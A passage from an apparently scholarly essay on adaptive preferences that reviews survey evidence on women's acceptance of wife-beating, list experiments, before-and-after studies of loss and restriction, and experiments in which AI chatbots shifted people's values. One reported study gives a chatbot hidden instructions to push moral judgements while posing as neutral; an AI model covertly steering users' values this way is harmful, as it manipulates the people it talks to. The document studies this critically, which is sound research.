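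Suppose an elicitor summarises 100 people's views and gets ten of them the wrong way round. If everyone with an accurate summary confirms it, and so do half of those with a wrong one, five of the 95 confirmations are false. Asking has then cut the error rate from 10% to about 5%, which is useful, but 95 people saying "yes, that's right" would suggest a much lower rate. If people caught only 12% of the mistakes, as in New York, about 9% of the confirmations would be false.

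The true rate could be higher or lower. People may be quicker to dispute a summary in somebody else's words than an answer they marked themselves. But an honest summary is more likely to misstate an opinion slightly than to reverse it, and a slight misstatement is probably harder to spot. If Ruth says she sometimes wishes she read more and the summary says she wants to become a reader, she may well agree. When the elicitor returns a week later, she may describe herself that way without prompting, and her answer will look like independent support for the summary.

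An elicitor could guard against this by keeping Ruth's original words and showing them to her beside the summary. It could also write two summaries, one that overstates her wish to read and one that understates it, and ask her which is closer without saying which it believes. It should probably ask for her reasons only after she has chosen, because she will then at least be defending a description she picked herself.

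## Surveys asking women whether wife-beating is justified

People in the experiments with false records risked little by answering honestly. A woman asked about wife-beating may risk more, because her neighbours could disapprove of one answer and the interviewer of the other. Women's acceptance of violence is also a standard example of adaptation, and large surveys seem to show that such acceptance is common. Researchers have tested those surveys by rewording the questions and by letting people answer without revealing their view.

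### The standard questions

Most of the figures come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running programme of household surveys in low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers ask whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife if she burns the food, argues with him, goes out without telling him, neglects the children or refuses to have sex with him. *Attitudes towards domestic violence in 49 low- and middle-income countries* (Sardinha and Nájera Catalán, 2018) compares answers from surveys carried out between 2005 and 2017. On average, 41% of women and 32% of men accepted at least one of the five reasons. Among women, the figure ranged from 2% in the Dominican Republic to 92% in Guinea. In Mali, 76% of women accepted at least one reason, compared with 53% of men.

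In 36 of the 49 countries, women were more likely than men to say that wife-beating is justified. Results like this make people suspect adaptation, since women are the ones who are beaten. But the same result would also appear if women were under more pressure than men to give the traditional answer.

More recent surveys suggest that acceptance is falling. *Trends in the acceptability and prevalence of intimate partner violence* (Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, 2026) uses answers from 1.9 million women in 69 countries between 1999 and 2024. It counts a woman as accepting violence unless she rejected all five reasons, so an answer of "I don't know" to one of them would presumably count as acceptance. By this measure, acceptance fell in 44 of the 47 countries with at least two surveys, by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, a country at 41% in 2012 would have reached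 about 24% by 2025, so current levels are probably lower than those in the older surveys. In 21 countries that an earlier study had covered, however, the decline slowed from 1.8 points a year before 2011 to 0.9 afterwards.

Acceptance tended to fall faster in countries where income, health and education had improved faster about four years earlier. Vartanova and colleagues think this lag is too short for one generation to have replaced another, so individual women must have changed their answers. One possible explanation is that women had adapted to narrow options and the adaptation wore off as their options widened. Another is that they had learned what educated people consider the right answer, and Vartanova and colleagues accept that they may have measured a fall in public rather than private acceptance. Reported violence also tended to fall faster where acceptance did, but chance could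 just about explain the weak correlation, and women's reports of violence are open to similar pressures.

### Which wife the question brings to mind

The standard questions don't mention why the wife went out or why she argued. Yount, Halim and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey Experiment of Women’s Attitudes About Intimate Partner Violence Against Women*, tested whether this matters. They interviewed 496 women in six villages in rural Bangladesh who were or had been married, each randomly assigned one of three versions of the questions. The first used the wording of the 2007 Bangladeshi survey, which asked about disobeying elders instead of burning food. In the second, the wife had a good excuse, for example that she went out without telling her husband because someone brought news that her mother was very ill. In the third, she was wilfully at fault, and went to her parents' house just for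 fun.

The table gives the estimated probability that a woman said the beating was justified.

| What the wife does | She has an excuse | Standard wording | She is wilfully at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out without telling him | .08 | .47 | .50 |
| Neglects the children | .02 | .45 | .67 |
| Argues with him | .01 | .51 | .63 |
| Refuses to have sex | .01 | .38 | .40 |
| Disobeys elders | .01 | .57 | .70 |
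| At least one of these | .09 | .67 | .80 |

Depending on the version, a researcher could report that 9% or 80% of these women accept wife-beating. The versions describe different behaviour, so this isn't strictly a framing effect. They also differ in more than the wife's intentions. In the version with an excuse, the wife argues because her husband has stayed at home out of laziness while the food runs out, but in the wilful version she is quarrelsome by nature.

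With the standard wording, each woman had to decide what kind of wife the interviewer meant, and most seem to have imagined one who was at fault. If everyone who heard that wording imagined either the wife with the excuse or the wilful one, and answered accordingly, about 95% must have imagined the wilful wife to give a probability of .38 for refusing sex (0.95 × .40 + 0.05 × .01 ≈ .38). For neglecting the children, the share would be about two-thirds.

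The same calculation gives a very different result for Uganda. Tsai, Kakuhikire and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring personal beliefs and perceived norms about intimate partner violence*, gave similar versions to 1,334 men and women in a rural parish. On average, people justified violence in 0.77 of the five situations when the wife had an excuse, 1.26 with the standard wording and 2.74 when she was at fault. On the same assumption, only about a quarter imagined a wilful wife when they heard the standard wording. The comparison is rough because the sample included men and the stories were not identical. But it suggests that people in two countries could hold the same opinions and still report quite different levels of acceptance, because they fill in the missing details differently.

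Yount and colleagues found one small framing effect in the strict sense. When interviewers first asked what other people in the community believed, women who heard the wilful version were marginally more likely to justify beating for two of the five reasons.

### How women explained their answers

Researchers also held cognitive interviews with 27 other women from the same villages, using follow-up questions to find out how each woman understood a question and arrived at her answer. One woman, asked whether a husband was right to beat his wife, said "Yes, that is the way it is" and explained that society had set it up like this. When the interviewer asked for her own opinion, she said "No, it is not right." She may have taken the first question to be about custom. Another woman asked what use her opinion would be, since she could do nothing if she made a mistake and her husband beat her.

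A third woman said that a husband was justified in one sense but not another. The standard questions give someone like her no good way to answer, and in this study they came with a follow-up that began "If you had to choose". Other women firmly approved or disapproved. A 19-year-old said that a husband beats his wife for her faults and is right to do so, while some women called such husbands ignorant or evil.

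The women who first said yes and then no seem to have misreported their views at first, which makes them look more adapted than they are. But the follow-up question may have influenced them. An interviewer who acknowledges that society has set things up this way, and then asks for the woman's own opinion, comes close to suggesting that her opinion should be different. Tsai and colleagues report that women changed their answers much more often than men did in related interviews, which are described in Schuler, Yount and Lenzi (2012), *Justification of Wife Beating in Rural Bangladesh*. That could mean that the women had been hiding their views, or that they were working them out as they talked. Yount and colleagues say they can't estimate how much of the approval was social desirability bias.

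### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without requiring any of them to admit to it. Suppose a researcher divides 2,000 women at random into two groups of 1,000:

1. The first group hears three statements, for example that girls should go to school. Each woman says how many of the three she agrees with, but not which ones. The average is 1.8.
2. The second group hears the same three statements and a fourth, that a husband may beat his wife. The average is 2.1.
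3. Chance aside, the two groups should agree with the first three statements equally often, so the extra 0.3 must come from the fourth. Each woman who agrees with it adds one to her count, which means that about 30% of the group agree.

If a woman answers "two", the interviewer can't tell which two she means. But if she agrees with all four, her count reveals her view of wife-beating, so she may say "three" instead. The method also assumes that adding the fourth statement doesn't change how women respond to the others. It needs large samples, because women's differing opinions about the first three statements make the averages noisy. With only 100 women in each group, chance could easily move the estimate by 15 points.

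Asadullah, De Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Gender Attitudes Using List Experiments*, used a list experiment with 2,020 girls in rural Bangladesh, whose average age was 17.5. Each girl held four stones behind her back and moved one from her right hand to her left for every statement she agreed with. At the end she told the interviewer how many stones were in her left hand. The average was 2.19 stones when the list left out the statement about violence and 2.48 when it was included, which implies that about 30% of the girls agreed that a husband may hit his wife. When interviewers asked directly, 5% agreed.

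Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Hidden Support for Physical Intimate Partner Violence*, ran a similar experiment with 809 men and women in rural Ethiopia, using the statement that it is acceptable for a wife "to sometimes be beaten by a husband". In both studies the lists generally showed more support than the direct questions, so people seem to have understated their approval when asked directly.

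| Who answered | What they approved of | Asked directly | Estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls in Bangladesh | Violence by a husband | 5% | 30% |
| Girls in Bangladesh | Marrying a girl off before 18 | 2% | 24% |
| All adults in the Ethiopian study | Wife-beating | 18% | 28% |
| Women | Wife-beating | 20% | 26% |
| Adults with up to three years of school | Wife-beating | 16% | 40% |
| Adults with four or more years of school | Wife-beating | 19% | 17% |

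The gaps in Bangladesh are far too large to be due to chance. In Ethiopia, chance could explain the gaps for the whole sample and for women, but probably not the gap for people with little schooling. Gibson and colleagues wondered whether Ethiopian women overstate their approval, because 63% of women but only 28% of men justified wife-beating in the 2016 national survey. If women do overstate it, the lists should have shown less support among them than the direct questions did. The lists showed slightly more, but only about 80 people, men and women together, answered the direct question about beating, so the study could easily have missed some overstatement.

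Some women in the Bangladeshi villages where Yount and colleagues worked apparently hid their disapproval of beating, whereas the girls in the other Bangladeshi study hid their approval. The girls probably saw disapproval as the respectable answer. They were younger and better educated than the women, and BRAC, the country's largest non-governmental organisation, had trained their interviewers. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, BRAC had also run clubs that taught girls about marital rights and the law.

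The gap between the lists and the direct answers about violence was 12 points wider in villages that had the clubs. Support for violence in the lists was 11 points higher there, while the clubs made no difference to the direct answers. Asadullah and colleagues suggest that girls in these villages were telling interviewers what programme staff would want to hear. But if the clubs had only taught girls to hide their approval, support in the lists should have stayed the same. The clubs may have provoked some resentment or made girls respond differently to the lists, or the difference may be partly chance.

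What the girls were agreeing to is also unclear. In English, the statement was that a husband may hurt his wife "under any circumstances". Taken literally, that includes wives with a good excuse, and hardly any of the women in Yount's study approved of beating such wives. If the girls took it to mean that some circumstances could justify violence, 30% is more believable, since 28% of Bangladeshi women in the 2014 national survey accepted at least one of the standard reasons.

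### Doubts about the lists

A list experiment is harder to answer than a yes-or-no question, and respondents with little schooling may not understand or trust it. In *Using a List Experiment to Measure Intimate Partner Violence*, Gilligan, Hidrobo and colleagues (2021) used lists to ask 1,399 women in very poor rural households in Ethiopia about violence they had suffered in the past year, rather than their attitudes to it. When interviewers asked directly, between 3% and 8% of women reported each form of violence. The list estimates were generally lower, and some were negative.

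The true percentage of women who have suffered violence can't be negative. Gilligan and colleagues think some women were "fleeing", or lowering their count to distance themselves from a list that mentioned violence. For example, if five women in 100 have suffered violence and add one to their count, but eight others react to the statement by reporting one item too few, the average falls by 0.03 and the estimate is minus 3%. Fleeing seemed stronger for more sensitive forms of violence and for lists with no other sensitive items.

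Chance is another possible explanation. None of the estimates differed reliably from the direct answers, and a noisy method will sometimes produce a negative estimate when few people have had the experience. The journal version, *Using a list experiment to measure intimate partner violence* (2024), calls the evidence for fleeing suggestive.

Results from other countries are mixed. Gilligan and colleagues cite studies in Sri Lanka, Vietnam, Rwanda, Nigeria and Burkina Faso that found more violence with lists than with direct questions, and studies in Peru and Ethiopia that found similar figures with both methods. Asadullah and colleagues describe an experiment in Côte d'Ivoire in which Chuang and colleagues measured the same sensitive behaviours with two different sets of harmless statements. For most behaviours the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain, which suggests that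 the list method is also open to framing effects.

Confusion can also inflate an estimate. Someone who decides at random whether to move each stone will move 1.5 on average for three statements and 2 for four, so a group of people who were all guessing would appear to show 50% support. Guessing can't be the main explanation for the result in Bangladesh, because a girl who guessed on three statements would move no stones one time in eight, and no girl in the study reported zero. If some girls under-reported their count to distance themselves from the statement about violence, the true figure would be higher than 30%.

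### What the two kinds of error do to the evidence for adaptation

Vague wording can make adaptation look more common than it is, because a woman who thinks beating is unjustified in most cases may still say yes if she imagines a wife she blames. Fear of disapproval can hide or exaggerate adaptation, depending on whose disapproval she fears. A more detailed question doesn't reduce that fear, and a list experiment can still use vague statements. Researchers could address both problems by putting a detailed story into a list experiment, but none of these studies did.

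Misreporting in both directions also makes the trend harder to interpret. Suppose that 40 in 100 women privately approved of wife-beating 20 years ago, and 40 in 100 still do. Twenty years ago, 20 of the 60 who disapproved said they approved, to fit in with their neighbours, so a survey found 60% approval. Now, 20 of the 40 who approve say they don't, because they have heard the campaigns, so a survey finds 20%. Measured approval has fallen by 40 points, though private approval hasn't changed. Misreporting is unlikely to have distorted the actual trend this much, but direct questions alone can't show how much of the measured decline reflects a change in private approval.

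### From moral attitudes to endorsement

These surveys measured moral attitudes. A woman who says a husband is justified in beating his wife is judging the husband's conduct, usually in an imaginary marriage. She hasn't said she is willing to be beaten, or that she approves of being someone who puts up with it. Of the women quoted, one villager came closest to an endorsement when she said that every woman should have an "inner fear" of being beaten, so that she lives in a way that avoids it. She was approving of a motive, presumably one she had herself.

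The studies also provide little evidence of how the attitudes arose. Yount and colleagues did not ask women whether their own husbands had beaten them. In the study of girls, 72% were unmarried, so most could not have adapted to a husband's violence, though they might have adapted to the prospect of it.

Applying the lesson to endorsement assumes that questions about a woman's own preferences are vague in similar ways and that she feels similar pressure when answering them. Both seem likely. When the health visitor asks Leela whether she is glad not to mind eating last, Leela may think of an evening when there was plenty of food left, or of a month when there wasn't. She may also want to please the visitor, or worry that her mother-in-law will hear.

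A woman's moral views also may not show whether she approves of her own preferences. Leela might think it unjust that women eat last and still be glad that she has learned not to mind, because minding would only make her miserable. Her honest answer about whether the custom is just would then be misleading about whether she approves of not minding it.

A researcher could use a list to ask about endorsement more directly, with a statement such as "I wish I minded eating last". But a list experiment gives a figure only for a group. If it showed that 30 of every 100 women in Leela's village wished this, while only five said so openly, the visitor would have good reason to doubt what women there told her, but she still wouldn't know whether Leela was one of the 25 hiding it.

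## Studies of people before and after a loss, a failure or a new restriction

Even if the health visitor learned from a list experiment exactly how many women in Leela's village privately approve of eating last, she wouldn't know how many of them had adapted. Adaptation concerns how an attitude came about, which a survey on a single day can't show. Researchers come closer when they question people before and after something happens to them, or compare people who have been through it with people who haven't. But most of these researchers have asked how satisfied people are or what they expect to feel, and someone can be satisfied with her life without approving of the preferences that make it bearable.

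### Widows and widowers in Singur

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a single health survey, conducted in 1944 in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Widows were much less likely than widowers to describe their health as poor, but Sen did not conclude that they were healthier. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) gives a general explanation that would fit their answers. People who see no prospect of change may limit their desires to what seems feasible to avoid disappointment, and may take pleasure in small mercies.

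The comparison includes no earlier answers from the same women, so it can't show that they had lowered their standards. The widowers may really have been sicker. Husbands were usually older than their wives, and a man who lost his wife often lost the person who cooked for him and nursed him. (In more recent Indian data, widowed men between 25 and 59 compare slightly worse with married men, in their risk of death, than widowed women do with married women.)

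The two groups may also have understood the question differently. Sen mentions a common observation that a rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, may not understand the question or may answer it for her whole family. He thinks this habit helps sustain unequal arrangements. But a widow who answers for her family hasn't necessarily become content with less for herself.

Sen also describes a survey after the same famine that misled people because of who answered it. The researcher asked people at relief kitchens which of their relatives had died, and they named more men than women. More complete records showed that the famine had killed men and women in about the usual proportions. Women were over-represented at the kitchens, and a married woman typically has more male than female immediate relatives, since she counts her husband but not herself. A medical examination of the widows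 and widowers in Singur would have guarded against this sort of error by showing whether the widows were sicker than they said, but it would not have shown whether they had once complained more.

### Rising and falling incomes

The British Household Panel Survey questioned the same people every year, so researchers can compare people who have the same income now but had different incomes in the past. For example, three people might each earn £20,000, but one has earned that for years, another used to earn £30,000, and the third used to earn £12,000. If people adapt completely to their current income, all three should be equally satisfied with their finances. If they keep their old standards, the person whose income fell should be less satisfied than the one whose income stayed the same, and the person whose income rose should be more satisfied.

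Over ten years of the survey, people whose incomes had fallen over a long period were less satisfied than people with steady incomes, but people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. So people seem to have got used to gains more fully than to losses. When incomes were compared from one year to the next, however, people whose incomes had just risen were also less satisfied than people with steady incomes. Adaptation alone can't explain that, since it should at most cancel the pleasure of a rise. Perhaps some of them were working longer hours.

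Unlike Elster's fox, these people went on minding what they had lost, which is some evidence against assuming that anyone who loses something soon stops caring about it. But the comparison went back nine years at most, and Leela has eaten last for as long as she has been married. Someone whose salary has fallen may also have a mortgage that she took on when it was higher, which would leave her worse off than a neighbour who has always earned the lower salary. And the survey measured satisfaction, not what people preferred or whether they approved of their preferences. A person can be satisfied with £20,000 and still prefer £30,000, or be dissatisfied and wish she cared less about money.

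### Restrictions that have just taken effect

A change of income usually brings other changes that take time to unfold. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) includes three field studies of changes with a definite starting date: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a targeted smoking ban in Ontario and a politician taking office. Laurin compared people's opinions when they still expected the change with their opinions after it happened. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, people reported more favourable opinions afterwards.

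People can't have learned much about living under a ban that has only just begun, so better knowledge probably doesn't explain their change of mind. Laurin thinks people change how they see a new reality to make themselves feel better about it. Some people may instead have misreported their views because they were less willing to criticise a rule once it was law. Laurin measured attitudes to policies and politicians, so her results don't directly show whether people approved of their own change of mind.

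Laurin also notes that people begin to rationalise a change while they are still waiting for it. The attitudes she recorded before the change were therefore probably already more favourable than those people held before they knew it was coming, so her comparison would understate the shift.

The same thing could happen to Ruth if an assistant announced on Monday that it would lock her phone at nine every evening from Friday. She might dislike the idea on Thursday and approve of it by Saturday. One evening without her phone may have taught her something, but probably not enough to explain the change. She may also have started to accept the lock by Thursday. To learn what she thought of it while she could still refuse, the assistant would have to ask her before announcing it.

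How much people come to approve of a change seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion, while the Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less. Over a year, argument and experience can also change attitudes, so neither case isolates rationalisation as well as Laurin's studies do.

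### Expecting less from success after failing

Experimenters can also choose at random who suffers the setback. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent did this in six experiments with 1,304 people, as Pedersen reports in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020). In five of them, participants took a practice trial of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback by chance. In the other, the feedback concerned their academic performance. Participants then predicted how they would feel about doing well in future, and those who had received poor feedback expected less happiness from success. Failure could instead have made success look more attractive, and Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* sets out both possibilities.

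Because chance decided who got the poor feedback, this group can't have started out caring less about the test than the others did. People can also learn a good deal about their chances of success from a bad practice score, but very little about how pleasant success would be. Still, the lower forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who has just done badly might attribute a later top score to luck and reasonably expect to take less pride in it. Researchers can check the forecast by giving everyone a top score and asking how it feels.

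These experiments measured forecasts, and a forecast can change while the preference stays the same. If Ruth failed a choir audition, she might tell the interviewer that getting in wouldn't have made her very happy, and apply again the next week. She might also disapprove of her own sourness. If she stopped applying and said she was glad to have got over the idea, her forecast, her preference and her attitude to that preference would all have changed. The experiments don't show how often that happens.

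Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* describes a review of 235 studies of people who met obstacles to their goals, which concluded that adjusting a goal is often better than persisting. That fits Nussbaum's remark about opera singing, but the benefit of giving up a goal is not evidence that the goal was worthless. Ruth can stop applying to choirs and still think singing is wonderful. If she has to persuade herself that it isn't, she is likely to give bad advice to a friend who can still get into a choir.

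### When options widen

On Khader's account, people would give up adaptive preferences under better conditions, so the most direct test would be to follow people whose options improve. Sen expects such changes, arguing that politics and paid work outside the home can sharply alter how women perceive their own interests.

He quotes Zarina Bhatty's 1980 study of women in Allahabad who made beedis, a crude cigarette. Most said their families treated them better because of what they earned, and a substantial proportion felt that they should have a recognised economic role and an income of their own. That second opinion is fairly close to an endorsement, since the women presumably had the aim they were approving of. But they were already earning, and some may have taken the work because they already held that opinion.

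Earning money doesn't always change how a woman sees herself. Sen also cites Maria Mies's study of lace makers in Narsapur, who produced for the world market but worked at home, and whose employers treated lace-making as a spare-time activity for housewives. According to Mies, the women saw lace-making as a supplement to their husbands' work and hardly as work at all. Perhaps a new income changes a woman's view of herself only if she and the people around her recognise it as hers, but a comparison of two trades in two different places can't establish that.

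A stronger study would offer outside jobs by lottery and question the women before the draw and again a year later. Some would be questioned only at the end, in case the first interview changes their minds. The visitor could ask each woman whether she wanted to eat with the others and, separately, whether she was glad not to mind eating last. The two answers might change at different speeds. With wages of her own, Leela might soon want to eat with the others while still believing that a good wife wouldn't want to. Anyone who then went by that belief rather than her new wish would keep her eating last.

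### Patients who have left the condition behind

Patients often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. Riis, Loewenstein and Baron cite a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at .56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed .39. The patients may have adapted to dialysis, or they may know better than healthy people what it is like. People who once had a condition might seem able to tell which explanation is right.

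*Misremembering colostomies?* (2006) reports a survey of people who had had a colostomy, an operation that brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Of the 195 patients who answered by post, 100 had since had the operation reversed. The researchers also questioned 567 members of the public online. They asked about quality of life and used the time trade-off, a method in which people say how many years of good health they would consider as good as a longer period with the condition. Someone who thinks nine healthy years are as good as ten with a colostomy gives life with a colostomy a utility of 0.9.

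Former patients gave life with a colostomy much lower utilities than current patients did, and their answers resembled those of the public. The researchers suggest that former patients weren't remembering their experience accurately, and may have relied on a general theory of how a colostomy affects life. If so, they had lost much of the knowledge that made them worth consulting.

This is a problem for Mill's view that we should listen to people who have tried both alternatives. Former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, and so have most current patients, who had working bowels before the operation. Both groups qualify as Mill's judges, but they disagree, and the difference between them is whether they have a colostomy now. Similarly, if Leela ate with her family for a year and then said that eating last had been miserable, the visitor would be inclined to believe her.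 She might be right, or she might be inferring how she felt from what she has since come to believe about how wives should live. A written record of what Leela said at the time would help the visitor judge.

However, the former patients may have remembered accurately. Many of them probably expected a reversal from the start, had the bag while still recovering from an illness, and never had much reason to get used to it. Their months with a colostomy could have been worse than a typical year for someone who has one permanently. The former patients' close agreement with people who had mostly never had a colostomy supports the researchers' explanation, but only ratings made before the reversal could confirm it.

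Differences in how people use a rating scale can also produce such gaps. *It Must be Awful for Them* found that people's ratings of a health condition depend partly on how their own health compares with it. A healthy person might take 1 to mean the health of an athlete, while a patient takes it to mean the health of her neighbour. They could then give different numbers even if they agreed about what dialysis is like. This explanation is less plausible for the colostomy survey, because respondents to a time trade-off answer in years instead of marking a scale. The method measures a hypothetical first-order preference between a longer life with the condition and a shorter one without it. So current and former patients seem to differ in what they would choose, as well as in how they describe their lives.

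Health services have to decide whose answers to use. They often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count each year of life in proportion to its quality. In a lecture, Kahneman (2008) observed that the UK, like most other places, asks the public to value states of health, although patients' answers are known to differ substantially. Using the patients' dialysis rating instead of the public's increases the measured benefit of extending life on dialysis and reduces the measured benefit of a cure. If we treat the two dialysis figures as QALY weights, ten more years on dialysis are worth 5.6 QALYs by the patients' rating and 3.9 by the public's. A transplant that replaced ten years on dialysis with ten in perfect health would add 4.4 QALYs by the patients' rating and 6.1 by the public's.

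### Adaptation or better knowledge

Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptation. She defends the "mere-difference view", on which a disability makes someone different from other people but does not in itself make her worse off. If this view is true, a disabled person who says she lives well need not have talked herself into believing it. Critics who dismiss her testimony as adaptation have to assume that her disability is bad for her.

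Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that Barnes can't explain why it seems wrong to cause a disability. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes answers that they have misread her view and not appreciated the special problems of knowledge that arise when philosophers discuss disability. One can also think it wrong to force a drastic change on someone without thinking it leaves her worse off. But even if Barnes is right that observers shouldn't presume disabled people are mistaken, some disabled people could still have adapted their preferences, as anyone could.

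A disabled person's testimony about her life also doesn't settle what society owes her, as the philosopher Jessica Begon argues. Even if a woman who uses a wheelchair is right that her life is going well, her town should still put a ramp at the library.

To judge whether Ruth's life really is going well, it helps to ask which of her opinions have changed. Someone who lives with a condition learns about that condition, but has no special opportunity to learn about the alternative. If Ruth says that evenings at home are more enjoyable than she expected, she may well have discovered something. But if she says that choirs are for show-offs, it is hard to see how staying at home could have taught her that. This test works less well for people who become disabled as adults, since they may learn that things they used to value mattered less than they had thought.

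Patients may rate dialysis higher than healthy people do because they know that they can read and see friends during treatment. If so, healthy people who learn the same facts should raise their own estimates. If healthy people have full information and their estimates still don't change, adaptation becomes a more likely explanation, though the patients may know something that is hard to put into words.

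A third approach is to compare new colostomy patients who can expect a reversal with those who can't. In the first few months both groups should learn much the same about living with a colostomy, but only the second has to accept it as permanent. If satisfaction rises only in the second group, learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The groups may differ in why they had the operation, so researchers would have to allow for how ill the patients were. A patient who knows that her colostomy is permanent may also look harder for what she can still do than one who expects a reversal, in which case she would be adapting and learning at the same time.

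## Experiments on conversations with AI about moral questions and values

A person's attitudes may take months to adapt to a colostomy or a lost job, but a conversation can change her answers within minutes without changing her circumstances. Several recent experiments have tested this with AI chatbots, some instructed to persuade people and others instructed not to. The experiments measured moral judgements, political opinions and the relative importance of people's values. None asked people whether they approved of their own preferences, so anything the experiments suggest about endorsement is an inference.

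### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested something close to an ordinary request for help by asking 200 American participants to give advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and then rated, from 1 to 6, how much each of 19 short portraits of people resembled them.

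Only the second of the three rounds involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. All three models had the same instructions, which named no values and told them to act as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had put together from the same models' output.

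The main outcome was a "personal focus" score. Each participant's score was her average rating of seven personal portraits minus her average rating of ten social ones. The personal portraits described people who care about things like achievement, power, independence and pleasure, and the social ones described people who care about things like tradition, security and the welfare of others. A participant who averaged 4.0 on the personal portraits and 4.4 on the social ones would score −0.4, which is about where the groups began.

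Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to an AI moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts were between 0.37 and 0.51 of a standard deviation, and each is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the movement came from higher ratings for achievement and power. People's ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

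By the third round, which involved no AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. About a third of that narrowing happened because the control group's scores were still rising. The people who had talked to an AI had returned only part of the way to their starting scores. By a rough calculation, each estimate could be off by a quarter of a point in either direction, so the study can't rule out a small lasting effect.

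It is also unclear what caused the shift. Participants who had a conversation had to send at least five messages and spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, compared with nine for the control group. They may have shifted because they thought about the dilemma for longer. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas the live models could raise new ones. A better control group would spend the same time writing down their own thoughts, and another would read a transcript of someone else's conversation.

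Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on the priorities of the Western, educated and wealthy populations whose values the models tend to express. Participants' advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But people who borrowed more did not move further. The researchers also didn't score which course of action people recommended, so we don't know whether the person with the job offer got different advice.

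Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans how far the government should cut or raise defence spending, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. The first argued for cuts, the second for increases, and the third had instructions to take neither side. Average support for spending fell by 0.44 points after conversations with the first, rose by 0.18 after the second and fell by 0.25 after the third.

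This study is weak evidence that a neutral model can move people's preferences, though Rahman and colleagues cite it as such. After Wise and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, only the group that heard the case for cuts had changed reliably. Nobody answered twice without a conversation in between, so the fall in the neutral group could have come from answering the question a second time. The study's breakdown by political affiliation also lists more people in the neutral group under increasing spending (24) than under decreasing it (17), which fits a falling average only if the falls were larger than the rises.

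Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved away from the chatbot's position, which they call a backfire effect. A third of conservatives favoured an increase after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, but so did a quarter of those who talked to the neutral one, a difference of three people with 35 conservatives in each group.

### Chatbots that set out to change a judgement

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, gave their chatbot the opposite kind of instruction. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and later excluded one because of incomplete data. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, they talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.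 The chatbot ran on Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Its instructions described it as having a "neutral position" and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, participants chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The experimenter told participants that she couldn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, which should have reduced any wish to impress her.

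| What the chatbot did | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks. The standardised effect sizes did grow, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

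Whether the effect lasted is also harder to establish than it appears from the table, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way without any persuasion. For example, a participant who gives the manager an 8 on a day when her own boss has annoyed her will probably give a lower number two weeks later, whatever the chatbot said. This drift isn't visible in the table's results for the unrelated chats, because their average mixes high ratings that would fall with low ones that would rise.

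Teng and colleagues therefore looked separately at acts that people had rated above 5 before an unrelated chat. Those ratings didn't fall reliably over the five minutes, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect of the persuasion. But they did fall over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two groups also narrowed. The paper doesn't report a test comparing the groups' changes from first to last rating, which would show how much of the effect was left.

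Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, provide better evidence that such changes can last. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and one that reasoned from consequences for overall welfare. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. The final analysis included 124 of the 160 recruits. Because both groups answered on the same schedule, any general drift in judgments should have affected them equally.

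In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm. In the other ten it doesn't, so rules and consequences both count against it. The standard calculation for this kind of test separates two inclinations:

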